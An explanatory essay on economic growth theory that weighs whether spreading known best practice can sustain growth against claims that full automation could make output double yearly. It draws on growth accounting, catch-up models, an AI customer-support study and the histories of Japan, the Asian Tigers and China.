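# Growth without human labour: automated production and the limits of spreading best practice

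## What makes an economy grow, and the question at issue

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output of goods and services. In the United States, output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). All of that growth has depended on human workers, since a new factory is of little use until someone staffs it. Economists and AI researchers now disagree about what would happen if machines could do every job in production, including building more machines. Some calculate that output could then double about once a year. Others expect AI to leave the growth rate close to its historical level, at least for a decade or two. The disagreement depends on a few ideas from growth theory, most of which predate the computer industry.

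### Output and what goes into it

Output here means real output, the quantity of goods and services produced, adjusted for changes in prices. Labour is the hours people work, usually adjusted for the age and education of the workforce. Capital is the stock of things firms use to produce other things, such as machine tools, buildings and software.

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Over long periods it changes a great deal, and by different amounts for different goods. In 1895 an average American worker had to work 260 hours to earn the price of a one-speed bicycle; in 1997 it took 7.2 hours. For a Steinway piano, the time fell only from 2,400 hours to about 1,108. Both comparisons come from *The Reality of Economic Growth*, a textbook chapter by the economist J. Bradford DeLong.

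Labour productivity has a weakness as a measure of how well people produce things: it rises whenever each worker gets more equipment, even if nobody has learned anything. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The method that separates the sources of growth is growth accounting, and it rests on one equation:

growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

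The weight α is capital's share of the income that production generates, commonly somewhere around a third.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), American private business outside farming produced 2.6% more in 2025 than in 2024, using 2.7% more capital and 1.1% more labour. The published figures imply a weight on capital of about 0.375, so capital contributed about 1.0 percentage point of the growth (0.375 × 2.7) and labour about 0.7 (0.625 × 1.1). That leaves 0.9 points for TFP, which differs from the official figure of 0.8 because of rounding. About two thirds of the year's growth came from using more labour and capital, and one third from getting more out of them.

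Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the output growth left after subtracting the contribution of inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook lists technological advances, better management and economies of scale among the reasons output per hour improves, and all of these can contribute to TFP. Copying a competitor can too. A firm that invents a better process and a firm that adopts it twenty years later both raise measured TFP, and the statistic does not separate the two effects.

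### Why more machines are not enough

A country can grow faster by building more capital, but only up to a point. In a workshop with ten workers and ten lathes, a second lathe for each worker helps a little, because the worker can set up one while the other runs. A third hardly helps.

Economists often use the production function Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K capital and L labour. Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%. Doubling capital again adds another 26%, but requires twice as many additional machines as the first doubling. Capital has diminishing returns because the labour working with the machines stays fixed.

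Wear makes matters worse, because machines break down and buildings decay roughly in proportion to how many there are. A growing stock of capital therefore needs a growing share of output to keep it in repair. Suppose that labour is fixed at one unit, that 5% of capital wears out each year and that people save and invest 20% of output. Capital then settles at 8 units and output at 2. Growth stops there because investment is 0.4 a year (20% of 2) and wear is also 0.4 (5% of 8). If people then double their saving to 40% of output, investment exceeds wear for some years, until capital reaches about 22.6 units and output about 2.83. Growth then stops again. Doubling the saving rate raises output permanently by 41%, but it does not produce lasting growth.

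Robert Solow devised this argument to correct an earlier theory. In his economics prize lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had treated the amount of capital per unit of output as a constant. On that assumption, an economy that needs four units of capital for each unit of yearly output grows by 3% a year if it invests 12% of its output, and by 6% if it invests 24%. The theory therefore seemed to imply that a country with plenty of idle workers could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow found this implausible, and the result no longer held when he let the ratio of capital to labour vary. In his model, a permanent rise in saving raises the level of output and speeds up growth for a while, but the lasting growth of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress, which he understood broadly.

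Solow's result depends on the assumption that investment cannot enlarge the workforce. An economy cannot use part of this year's output to manufacture more electricians for next year. This assumption has been safe for so long that it is easy to overlook, and the case for very fast automated growth depends largely on dropping it. If machines did the work of people, investment would add labour as well as capital, and output could again be proportional to capital, as it is in what economists call AK models.

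### Growth rates and doubling times

Because growth compounds, growth rates are easier to compare when converted into doubling times, or how long output takes to double. For an economy that grows continuously at a rate g, the doubling time is ln(2)/g, or about 0.69/g.

At 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At 10% it doubles in a little under seven years, and at 70% in almost exactly one. (A continuous rate of 70% means output rises by about 101% from one year to the next, because growth compounds within the year.) After a decade, an economy is 1.2 times its original size at 2% growth, 2.7 times at 10%, and about 1,100 times at 70%. An increase that large raises the question of how long such a rate could continue, which is separate from whether it could begin.

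### A higher level, a faster rate, a rising rate

People mean different things when they say that a technology will "boost growth". It may raise output once and leave the later growth rate unchanged. It may raise the growth rate to a higher constant. Or it may make the growth rate keep rising, so that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. Only this last case is accelerating growth. The table follows four imaginary economies that all start with an output of 100.

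| Economy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 2% per period | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| One-off rise of 20% in period 1, on top of 2% growth | 122 | 125 | 127 | 130 | 132 |
| Higher constant rate: 10% per period | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Accelerating: 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% | 102 | 106 | 115 | 133 | 175 |

After two periods the economy with the one-off rise is ahead, and the accelerating one looks barely different from the one where nothing happened. By the fifth period the accelerating economy is ahead. A few years of data can therefore be misleading, because a burst of growth may be a one-off rise and slow early growth may be the start of acceleration.

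Forecasts about AI fall under different rows of this table. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he puts at half of the economy's inputs. GDP, the total value of what a country produces, rises by 19%. This is a change of level, so if it were spread over twenty years, it would add a little under 0.9 percentage points a year to growth during that period and nothing afterwards.

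World economic growth has accelerated before. In his chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, DeLong estimates that world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1800, roughly 1% in the nineteenth century and about 2% in the twentieth, which means it doubled about every 460, 70 and 35 years respectively. Population growth also sped up, so total output accelerated even more. On his figures, its doubling time fell from some 190 years in the first period to about 19 in the last. DeLong acknowledges that estimates for the distant past are rough, but the change is far too large for measurement error to explain.

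In the United States, the long-run growth rate of income per person has stayed near 2% since 1870, even with the arrival of electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer. Jones takes this as a reason for caution about the next great invention, but still thinks it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate. Extrapolating from these 150 years in one country suggests that growth will stay steady, but the growth rate for the whole world has changed since 1500.

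### Known methods and new ones

Productivity can rise because producers take up a method that already exists or because somebody finds a better one. Best practice is the most productive method now in use for making a given good. The best-practice gap is the difference in productivity between the average producer and the best ones. Diffusion, the spread of existing methods to producers who do not yet use them, narrows this gap, but only new knowledge moves the frontier, which is the highest productivity that anyone reaches with present knowledge.

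Suppose ten bakeries have the same ovens and the same number of staff. One uses a method that yields 100 loaves per hour of work and the other nine make 50, so the average is 55. If the nine gradually learn the better method, the average rises to 100, a gain of 82% without any new ideas. If this takes thirty years, productivity grows by about 2% a year, roughly the long-run American average. Growth then stops, because all ten bakeries use the better method. A statistician who saw only the average would see thirty years of steady growth and no sign that it was about to end.

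Real diffusion is slower and less complete than this. Learning a method can require machinery, skilled people or a large enough market, and one country's best practice may suit another poorly. DeLong describes how the techniques of Britain's industrial revolution spread rapidly to western Europe and the United States, and more slowly to southern and eastern Europe and Japan. In the first half of the twentieth century, other industrial countries failed to adopt American mass production in full, and the United States kept a unique lead. Somebody also usually improves on the best method before the last producer has learned it, so the gap reopens. In practice the two sources of growth overlap, and economists cannot tell them apart using aggregate TFP alone.

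### The two theses

The first thesis is that growth from spreading known methods alone has a limit, which only new knowledge can raise, because each producer who catches up leaves less catching up to do. Defenders of this thesis can accept that the limit may be far off. Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, allows that better markets and the adoption of best-practice technology can sustain growth for decades and even centuries.

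The other thesis is that production could double quickly if machines did every task it needs, because output could then go into making more machines, factories and robots to staff them, without human labour. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates a doubling time of roughly a year, using American production methods from 2017. He measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because he argues that prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful. He also assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself.

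These theses are compatible. Even if the first is right and diffusion runs out, an automated economy could still expand at a fixed frontier by making more copies of what it already has. Output would then grow because inputs grow, including labour, but TFP need not rise.

Doubling every year, however, is a high but constant growth rate, so evidence for it is not yet evidence that growth would keep accelerating. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic models, machines that can replace human labour and build more machines make output grow exponentially even if they never improve, but growth accelerates only if the number of machines that one machine can build in a year keeps rising.

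The case for yearly doublings assumes full automation, so its weight depends first on how plausible that assumption is. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, an earlier and more technical piece, Binder argues that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen, and he concedes that they may be right. Jones argues that full automation is a demanding assumption, because a few essential tasks that machines cannot do may hold back all the others. He thinks the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of tasks.

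Full automation does not exist today. Binder writes that current AI systems are not close to doing all human work at a competitive cost, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. The economy has few autonomous robots, and the machine tools for building more are in short supply.

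## Why growth from spreading known methods runs out

The economic historian Joel Mokyr described the limit in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), in a passage that opens *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2017). Mokyr called the narrowing of the best-practice gap "technological progress without inventions", but somebody had to invent the leaders' methods. If invention stopped, closing the gap would bring smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none.

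Growth from spreading known methods runs out because firms have nothing better left to copy, whereas the workshop with too many lathes was short of workers. A firm halfway to best practice has half as much left to learn as when it started, and a firm that has reached best practice can only copy methods as good as its own.

Mokyr argues that growth before 1750 came mostly from better markets and institutions, and less from new technology. This growth lasted for centuries but was slow. The highest estimate he cites is that real income in England rose by 580% between 1086 and 1688, or about 0.3% a year, and he notes that medievalists tend to favour much lower figures.

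Known methods spread slowly partly because of what Mokyr calls access costs. A producer has to find out whether anyone has solved a problem, then obtain the solution and check that it works. Printing and the movement of skilled workers between towns made this easier. A technology that cut access costs nearly to zero would let an economy close its best-practice gap much sooner, but it would not add any new methods to copy.

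### The catch-up equation

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, gave the argument a simple mathematical form. Let T be productivity at the frontier and A the level that producers achieve on average. Each year the average closes a fixed fraction c of the distance:

yearly change in A = c × (T − A)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × (T/A − 1). It depends on how far the average is behind the frontier, and it is zero when A equals T.

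Nelson and Phelps were mainly interested in c, which they thought depended on education. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt new techniques earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because schooling helped farmers judge which techniques were promising. Less educated farmers had good reason to wait and see how the techniques worked for their neighbours.

Suppose the frontier stays at 100, the average starts at 65, and producers close 5% of the remaining gap each year. In the first year the average rises by 1.75 (5% of 35), which is growth of 2.7%. By the fourteenth year half the gap has closed and growth is down to 1.1%. The average approaches 100 but never passes it, so the total gain cannot exceed 54%.

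Now let the frontier grow by 1% a year, with everything else the same.

| Years elapsed | Average, frontier fixed at 100 | Growth over the next year | Average, frontier growing 1% a year | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 2.7% | 65.0 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 79.0 | 1.3% | 81.1 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 87.5 | 0.7% | 95.1 | 1.4% |
| 30 | 92.5 | 0.4% | 108.4 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 97.3 | 0.1% | 135.6 | 1.1% |

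When the frontier is moving, growth in the average slows as the gap narrows, until it matches the frontier's growth rate. Producers then keep copying new methods as they appear, and the average stays at a constant fraction of the frontier. If the frontier grows at rate λ, that fraction is c/(c + λ), here 0.05/0.06, or about 83%.

The two economies grow at similar rates in the first decade, averaging 2.0% a year with the fixed frontier and 2.2% with the moving one. But growth with the fixed frontier is approaching zero, while the other economy can keep growing for as long as invention continues.

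Faster copying does not change the long-run growth rate either. If producers closed 10% of the gap each year instead of 5%, the average would settle at about 91% of the moving frontier instead of 83%. Output would be permanently about 9% higher, but it would still grow by 1% a year. Even instant copying would raise output only 20% above the 5% case. Nelson and Phelps concluded that education that speeds up copying raises output in the long run only if the frontier is moving, because slow learners eventually catch up with a frontier that stands still.

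Nelson and Phelps described their models as "excessively simple". One serious simplification is that growth is proportional to T/A − 1, so the equation predicts very fast growth for any producer far enough behind. With c at 5%, a producer at a tenth of the frontier would grow by 45% a year. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a logistic version, in which growth from copying is c × (1 − A/T). The same producer then grows by 4.5% a year, and nobody can grow faster than c by copying alone. They suggest that the leaders' methods may be hard for a producer far behind to use, perhaps because those methods call for a different mix of equipment and skills.

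In the logistic version, a follower may never catch up. If the leader grows by 2% a year and a follower's own inventions give it 0.5%, the follower needs a c above 1.5% to keep pace. Otherwise it falls further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two forms on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fit the data better. They estimated that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States, and 22 of those did fall further behind, though they note that this was not a formal test of the model. The choice between the two forms matters little for Mokyr's argument, because growth from copying falls to zero at the frontier in both. In the logistic form, some producers may also stop gaining on the leaders long before they reach the frontier.

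### Why copying cannot outrun invention

Nelson and Phelps took the growth of the frontier as given, but in the model by Benhabib and colleagues, firms move it themselves. Each firm can keep its current technology, pay to adopt another firm's, or spend money on inventing a better one. A firm that adopts gets a method already in use, and which one it gets depends partly on luck. Because good methods are hard to find and put into practice, the new method is usually better than the firm's own but short of the frontier. Firms that invent go through creative spells, when their productivity grows, and stagnant ones, when it does not. In equilibrium, the least productive firms adopt and the most productive ones do most of the inventing.

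The main result is that, if there is a best method in use at any given time, total productivity cannot in the long run grow faster than the productivity of the fastest inventors. A copier can catch up with the best firm but cannot pass it by copying, and the best firm improves only by inventing. In the journal version, Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2021) state that once growth is steady, the economy grows at exactly the inventors' maximum rate.

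Some earlier models of diffusion did produce endless growth from copying alone, because they assumed a distribution of productivity with no upper limit. Imagine that one firm in four is at least twice as productive as the worst firm, one in a hundred at least ten times, one in a million at least a thousand times, and so on without limit. Average productivity is then twice that of the worst firm. Suppose the firms at the bottom copy better ones until the worst firm is twice as productive as before. Above this new minimum the distribution has the same shape as the old one, so the average is again twice the minimum. There is just as much left to copy, and the process can be repeated for ever.

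Benhabib and colleagues call this "latent growth", because it was already present in the starting assumptions. If the distribution has no upper end, every method that anyone will ever know must already be in use at some firm. They regard this assumption as plainly false, but say it can be useful for studying growth over a few decades, when copying may well matter more than invention for most of the world. They also cite an earlier calculation by Perla and Tonetti in which there was a best method and no new ideas, and productivity grew for decades through copying and then levelled off.

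Copying can still affect long-run growth by changing how profitable it is to invent. A firm considering research knows that it can always copy if it falls behind, so the easier copying is, the less it loses by not inventing. But if copiers have to pay licence fees to the firm whose technology they use, wider copying makes invention more profitable.

This matters for any technology that makes copying much easier. In the example above, doubling the speed of copying raised output by about 9%. If faster copying also discouraged invention enough to cut frontier growth from 1% to 0.8% a year, the economy would be worse off after about fifty years than if copying had stayed slow. With good licensing, the long-run effect could be positive. Both outcomes are possible in the model, and which one occurs depends on the market and the law.

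### How large the gap is

The example put the average producer at 65% of the frontier. Economists have measured the real gap mostly in manufacturing, where they can compare factories in the same industry. In a survey that Benhabib and colleagues cite, Chad Syverson reports that American producers at the 90th percentile of productivity get about 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as those at the 10th. For China and India, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow put the ratio closer to five.

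The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), compiled with the Census Bureau, covers 86 American manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. It ranks the plants in each industry by productivity and compares the plant a quarter of the way from the top with the one a quarter of the way from the bottom. In the average industry in 2021, the more productive plant produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work. Much of this gap reflects better equipment. The ratio was about 1.7 for total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for equipment and materials.

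The gap has not been closing. In 1987 the ratios were about 2.3 for output per hour and 1.6 for TFP. The average gap also widened when statisticians gave large plants more weight, so small workshops cannot be the whole explanation. The catch-up equation predicts a gap that persists through decades of copying when the frontier keeps moving. Since the gap settles at λ/c as a share of the average, it can widen because invention has sped up or because copying has slowed down, and we cannot tell which from the dispersion figures.

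Some of the measured gap comes from differences in prices rather than methods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates output from revenue, adjusted for changes in price over time. If two wineries use the same process but one sells at twice the price under a famous label, that winery appears twice as productive because of a label that others can't copy.

Industries also contain very different businesses. The beverage industry, which has one of the widest productivity gaps, includes makers of soft drinks, bottled water, ice, beer, wine and spirits. Its better plants had more than three times the TFP of its worse ones in 2000, and about 1.8 times in 2021. An ice plant can learn little from a distillery, however productive the distillery is. Makers of vehicle bodies and trailers face more similar problems, and their ratio in 2021 was only 1.3.

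Good and bad years explain some of the productivity gap between plants, but a good part of it lasts. Benhabib and colleagues cite a study of American plants by Martin Baily and others, in which 42% of the plants in the most productive fifth in 1972 were still in that fifth in 1982. More than half had lost their position, but if the gap were due to luck alone, at most 20% would have kept it.

These data give a rough idea of the possible gain. If productivity within an industry follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, roughly as the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes it, the 2021 figures imply that a plant at the 90th percentile has about 1.5 times the TFP of the average plant, so the average is about 65% of that level, as in the example. Raising every plant to the level of the best 1% would raise TFP to about 2.3 times its present average. Both figures are probably too high, because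 they include the effects of famous brands and product differences, which are not methods that anyone could adopt.

### An AI assistant in customer support

AI is one way of spreading best practice, and customer support is a well-documented case. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read the conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, change or ignore. The assistant had been trained on past conversations, with particular attention to what the best agents did. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting.

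Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced and skilled gained almost nothing. After two months with the assistant, new agents did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

Better tools might have produced some of this gain without agents learning anything, but there is good evidence that the assistant was passing on the best agents' methods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, and that agents who had used the software kept some of their improvement when it broke down.

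The gains match the catch-up equation. The agents who were furthest behind gained most, and those at the frontier had nobody to copy. The best agents supplied the examples that made their colleagues more productive, but the company did not pay them extra. If an agent's good ideas are available to everyone the next day, that agent has less incentive to find new ones.

The study covers one kind of work in one company, and the assistant was built on a model from the GPT-3 family, far weaker than current systems. A stronger assistant might raise the average by more. It might also find better answers than any agent had thought of, and the top agents could then learn from it too. But those answers would be new knowledge, and Mokyr's limit applies only when no new knowledge is being added.

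### Could AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

A 14% gain is small next to what some researchers expect. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that human workers directed by highly capable AI could raise physical output about tenfold, before robots take over much of the work. They multiply three gains: expert guidance at every step doubles workers' productivity, excellent management triples an organisation's output, and the number of manual workers doubles as people move out of office jobs that AI has taken over. Together these give a twelvefold increase, or roughly tenfold.

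The threefold gain for organisations looks high compared with the American plant data. On the bell curve used above, even a plant in the top 1% has only about 2.3 times the average TFP of its industry. Around one plant in 35 produces three times the average per hour of work, but many of those plants have more or better machines, and good management cannot give every plant such machines at once.

Combining these gains also risks counting the same gain twice. A well-run plant is productive partly because its people are good at their jobs, so the gap between plants already includes some of the gap between workers. Doubling workers' productivity and tripling organisations' productivity gives six times the output per hour, a level that only about one plant in 500 reaches today on the same bell curve.

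Twice as many manual workers would not double output either, at least at first, because they would have to share the existing machines, and building more would take time. With the production function from the previous section, doubling labour while capital stays the same raises output by 59%.

Other considerations suggest a larger gain. If a few workers are many times better than the average, guidance that brought everyone near their level would much more than double productivity. Most studies of measured output find a fairly even spread around the average, but they tend to cover jobs in which nobody could produce ten or twenty times as much as a colleague. The estimate also compares people who do similar work in the same industry. That makes sense for the United States, but poorer countries are further from the best methods, so their possible gain is larger.

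A tenfold gain looks optimistic if AI only spreads what the best American producers already do. It is more plausible if AI also manages factories better than anyone does now. But then part of the gain would come from improving on the best current methods, and we can infer little about the size of that part from today's plants.

Even a full tenfold rise in output would be a one-time gain, because all three sources of growth would be used up once every worker had expert guidance, every organisation was well run and everyone who could move into manual work had done so. A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings, which would take about 115 years at 2% growth a year. If it happened in ten years, output would grow by 26% a year, faster than any large economy has grown for a whole decade.

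## What productivity history shows about catching up and leading

Countries that industrialised late have often done so faster than the countries that went first. According to *Technological Changes and Industrial Transformation* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Washington University in St. Louis, income per person took 65 years to rise from $2,000 to $4,000 (at 1990 prices) in the Netherlands, 55 in Britain, 45 in the United States and 35 in Canada, but only 15 in South Korea and 10 in Taiwan. That implies annual growth of 1% to 2% in the first four countries, about 5% in South Korea and about 7% in Taiwan. But South Korea and Taiwan are latecomers that succeeded, and many countries in Africa, South America and South Asia started further behind and have stayed behind.

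### Western Europe and Japan

Western Europe and Japan after the Second World War are the classic test of the catch-up equation. The table uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates from *The World Economy* (2001).

| | Income per person relative to the US, 1950 | Yearly growth, 1950–73 | Relative to the US, 1973 | Yearly growth, 1973–98 | Relative to the US, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
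| Western Europe | 48% | 4.1% | 69% | 1.8% | 66% |
| Japan | 20% | 8.1% | 69% | 2.3% | 75% |
| United States | 100% | 2.5% | 100% | 2.0% | 100% |

Growth fell by more than half in Western Europe and by nearly three quarters in Japan. Some of this was unrelated to catching up, because oil prices jumped in 1973 and growth slowed in the United States too. But American growth fell by only half a percentage point, compared with more than two points in Western Europe and nearly six in Japan.

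The equation fits the first period fairly well. If Western Europe had closed 6% of its gap with the United States each year, its income would have risen from 48% to 69% of the American level by 1973, which matches the actual figure. The same pace takes Japan from 20% to about 65%, close to the actual 69%. But the path is wrong, because the equation implies that Japan grew by about 25% in the first year, which never happened. Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic version avoids this problem.

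The second period fits less well. At 6% a year, Western Europe should have reached about 75% of American income per person by 1998, but it slipped to 66%. Shorter working hours explain part of the shortfall, so the gap in output per hour was smaller.

Much of this catch-up came from better methods. The economists Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau split growth into the contributions of capital, labour and technical progress, in a table reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*. From about 1960 to 1990, technical progress added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in France, 2.3 in West Germany and 3.1 in Japan, compared with about 1.5 in the United States from 1948 to 1990. It accounted for roughly 70% of growth in France and West Germany and 46% in Japan. Japan also invested heavily, and capital accounted for nearly half of its growth.

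### How the Asian Tigers grew

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, often called the Tigers, grew even faster than post-war Europe and for longer. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculated that the average Korean in 1990 was 638% richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for people outside Asia.

Young (1995), in *The tyranny of numbers*, found that most of the Tigers' growth came from using more labour and capital. Many economists had assumed that the Tigers were learning foreign methods very quickly. The table gives Young's results as Felipe and McCombie (2023) summarise them in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*.

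| Economy | Yearly output growth | Points from capital | Points from labour | Points from TFP | TFP's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.3% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Taiwan, 1963–90 | 9.4% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 28% |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.7% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 32% |

TFP growth of around 2% a year is respectable, but other countries have managed it without growing nearly as fast.

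Young's 1994 draft of *The Tyranny of Numbers* explains where the extra inputs came from. In Singapore, the share of the population in work rose from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990, as birth rates fell and more women took jobs. This alone added 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in income per person. Investment rose from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984, and the share of workers with at least a secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. In South Korea and Taiwan, people also moved from farms into factories and offices.

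These changes raise output a great deal, but an economy can make most of them only once. If the share of Singaporeans in work rose again by the same proportion, 96% of the population, counting children, would have jobs. The Soviet Union had also grown quickly by mobilising labour and capital, then stagnated when it had no more to mobilise. Krugman (1994) expected diminishing returns to slow the Tigers too, and this conclusion, published in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, made the research famous.

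The Tigers' growth did slow, to about 3% a year in South Korea and Taiwan and about 4% in Singapore in the decade before the pandemic. But they did not stagnate as the Soviet Union had, and there is a possible reason in Young's own figures. In the draft, TFP growth outside farming rose from about 1% a year in the 1970s to 2.5% in the 1980s in South Korea, and from 1.5% to 3.0% in Taiwan. These two economies were getting better at using their inputs as the growth of those inputs slowed.

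The Tigers doubled their output every seven to ten years, mostly by adding workers and machines, using methods that richer countries already had. They could not keep adding workers at that rate because they ran out of people to bring into factories and offices. An economy that manufactured its own labour would not face that limit.

### The dispute over Young's estimates

Singapore's figure was the most disputed. If a country builds capital very quickly without improving its methods, each additional machine should earn less. Young's data implied that the return on capital in Singapore fell from 37% in the mid-1960s to 13% in the mid-1980s. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, looked at what capital earned in financial markets and found no such fall.

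Hsieh then estimated TFP from prices instead of quantities. All income from production goes to workers or to the owners of capital. If output grows faster than inputs, then wages or the return on capital must be rising, so:

growth of TFP = labour's share × growth of wages + capital's share × growth of the rental price of capital

With accurate data, Hsieh's method gives the same answer as the usual one. His estimates of TFP growth roughly matched the standard ones for South Korea and Hong Kong, but were about one percentage point a year higher for Taiwan and more than two points higher for Singapore. He put Singapore's TFP growth between 1.5% and 2.2% a year, depending on the interest rate he used, while the standard method gave slightly negative figures for the same years. He concluded that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment.

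Young replied that Hsieh had made errors and left out changes in the tax code. Hsieh answered that taxes could not explain the difference. Fernald and Neiman (2011) offered a way to reconcile the two results, with evidence that Singapore subsidised capital, taxed firms unevenly and let some of them earn large pure profits. Both methods assume competitive markets, in which capital earns what it adds to output, but each of these conditions can make its earnings differ from that amount.

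Richard Nelson and Howard Pack raised a different problem with growth accounting, which can give capital too much credit when new techniques save labour. Such techniques can keep capital's share of income high even when capital is plentiful, and growth accounting weights capital's growth by that share. Felipe and McCombie calculated how large the error could be over thirty years. Singapore's estimated TFP growth rises from 0.1% a year to about 1.0% if machines are rather poor substitutes for workers, and to about 2.6% if they are very poor ones. The same correction raises estimated TFP growth in rich countries, so the Tigers' relative position does not change.

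Other estimates varied just as widely. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Not-So-Miraculous 'Asian Miracle'* reported that World Bank economists credited productivity with a third of growth in eight fast-growing Asian economies. In Kim and Lau's table, technical progress accounts for between 14% and 35% of the Tigers' growth, yet Felipe and McCombie report that Kim and Lau found none in a 1994 study. These differences are a good reason not to rely on any one country's TFP figure, including those for France and West Germany above.

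Even by Hsieh's highest estimate for Singapore, labour and capital account for about three quarters of its growth. Young's counts of workers, schooling and investment also do not depend on any theory of how to divide growth among its sources.

Felipe and McCombie would go further and abandon growth accounting. They borrow Nelson's comparison to a cake, where nobody can say what percentage is due to the flour. Inputs and methods work together, and firms invest partly because better methods make investment profitable. Even if capital accounts for 75% of growth, the economy would not necessarily have grown 75% as fast with its old methods.

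This criticism matters for the exhaustion argument. A Korean firm that bought a modern Japanese loom added to the capital stock, but it also acquired a method it had not used before. Growth accounting may credit much of the gain to capital, even though part of it came from diffusion. Young's results therefore show that the Tigers needed huge investment to catch up, but not how much they learned.

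### China

China was far behind the frontier for decades before it began to catch up. Gregory Chow estimated that technical progress contributed nothing to Chinese growth between 1952 and 1980. He left out the years from 1958 to 1969 because of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which Felipe and McCombie criticise as data mining. His estimate for the remaining years still suggests that a country far behind the frontier can copy very little of what more productive countries do.

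China's official figures show economic growth averaging nearly 10% a year for three decades after reforms began in 1978. In 2005, Olivier Blanchard and Francesco Giavazzi summarised estimates that put TFP growth at about 3% a year since the reforms, with signs of a slowdown. They suspected that China was still learning quickly but was also putting capital into the wrong industries, which would hide some of the gain from learning.

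China's economy officially grew by 5.0% in 2025, about half its earlier pace. Its income per person is still less than a third of the American level, even after adjusting for China's lower prices, whereas Japan's was more than two thirds when its fast growth ended. China's slowdown has causes other than a lack of methods to copy, including a shrinking workforce and a property slump. But in the catch-up equation, only a narrowing gap can slow a follower this much, and China's gap is still wide.

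### Technology arrives sooner but spreads less

The successful cases are a small part of the world. In De Long's *Cross-Country Variations in National Economic Growth Rates*, the gap between rich and poor countries widened greatly between 1870 and 1993. A country with twice another's income in 1870 typically had almost three times as much in 1993. But gaps narrowed among the countries that were in the richer half in 1870. De Long stresses that the early data are poor, and he had to reconstruct most of the 1870 figures by working backwards from 1993.

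Other economists had found that countries do converge, but each toward the income that its own investment and population growth would support, closing 2% to 3% of the gap each year. A poor country can reach that level and still be poor. De Long argues that poverty itself keeps the level low, because machinery is relatively expensive in poor countries and their populations grow faster. A small initial disadvantage in productivity can therefore become a large one in income.

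Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tracked how the use of 25 major inventions from about the past two centuries grew in 139 countries. They measured, for instance, the number of telephone lines relative to GDP. The curves of use over time have much the same shape everywhere, but they start later where a technology arrived later and level off lower where people use less of it even in the long run. Comin and Mestieri call these differences the adoption lag and the intensity of use.

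The average lag was 42 years, but it has shrunk greatly. The table gives some examples. Intensity is relative to 17 rich countries, mostly Western but including Japan.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before adoption | Average intensity of use relative to the rich group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Railways (passengers) | 1825 | 73 years | 63% |
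| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

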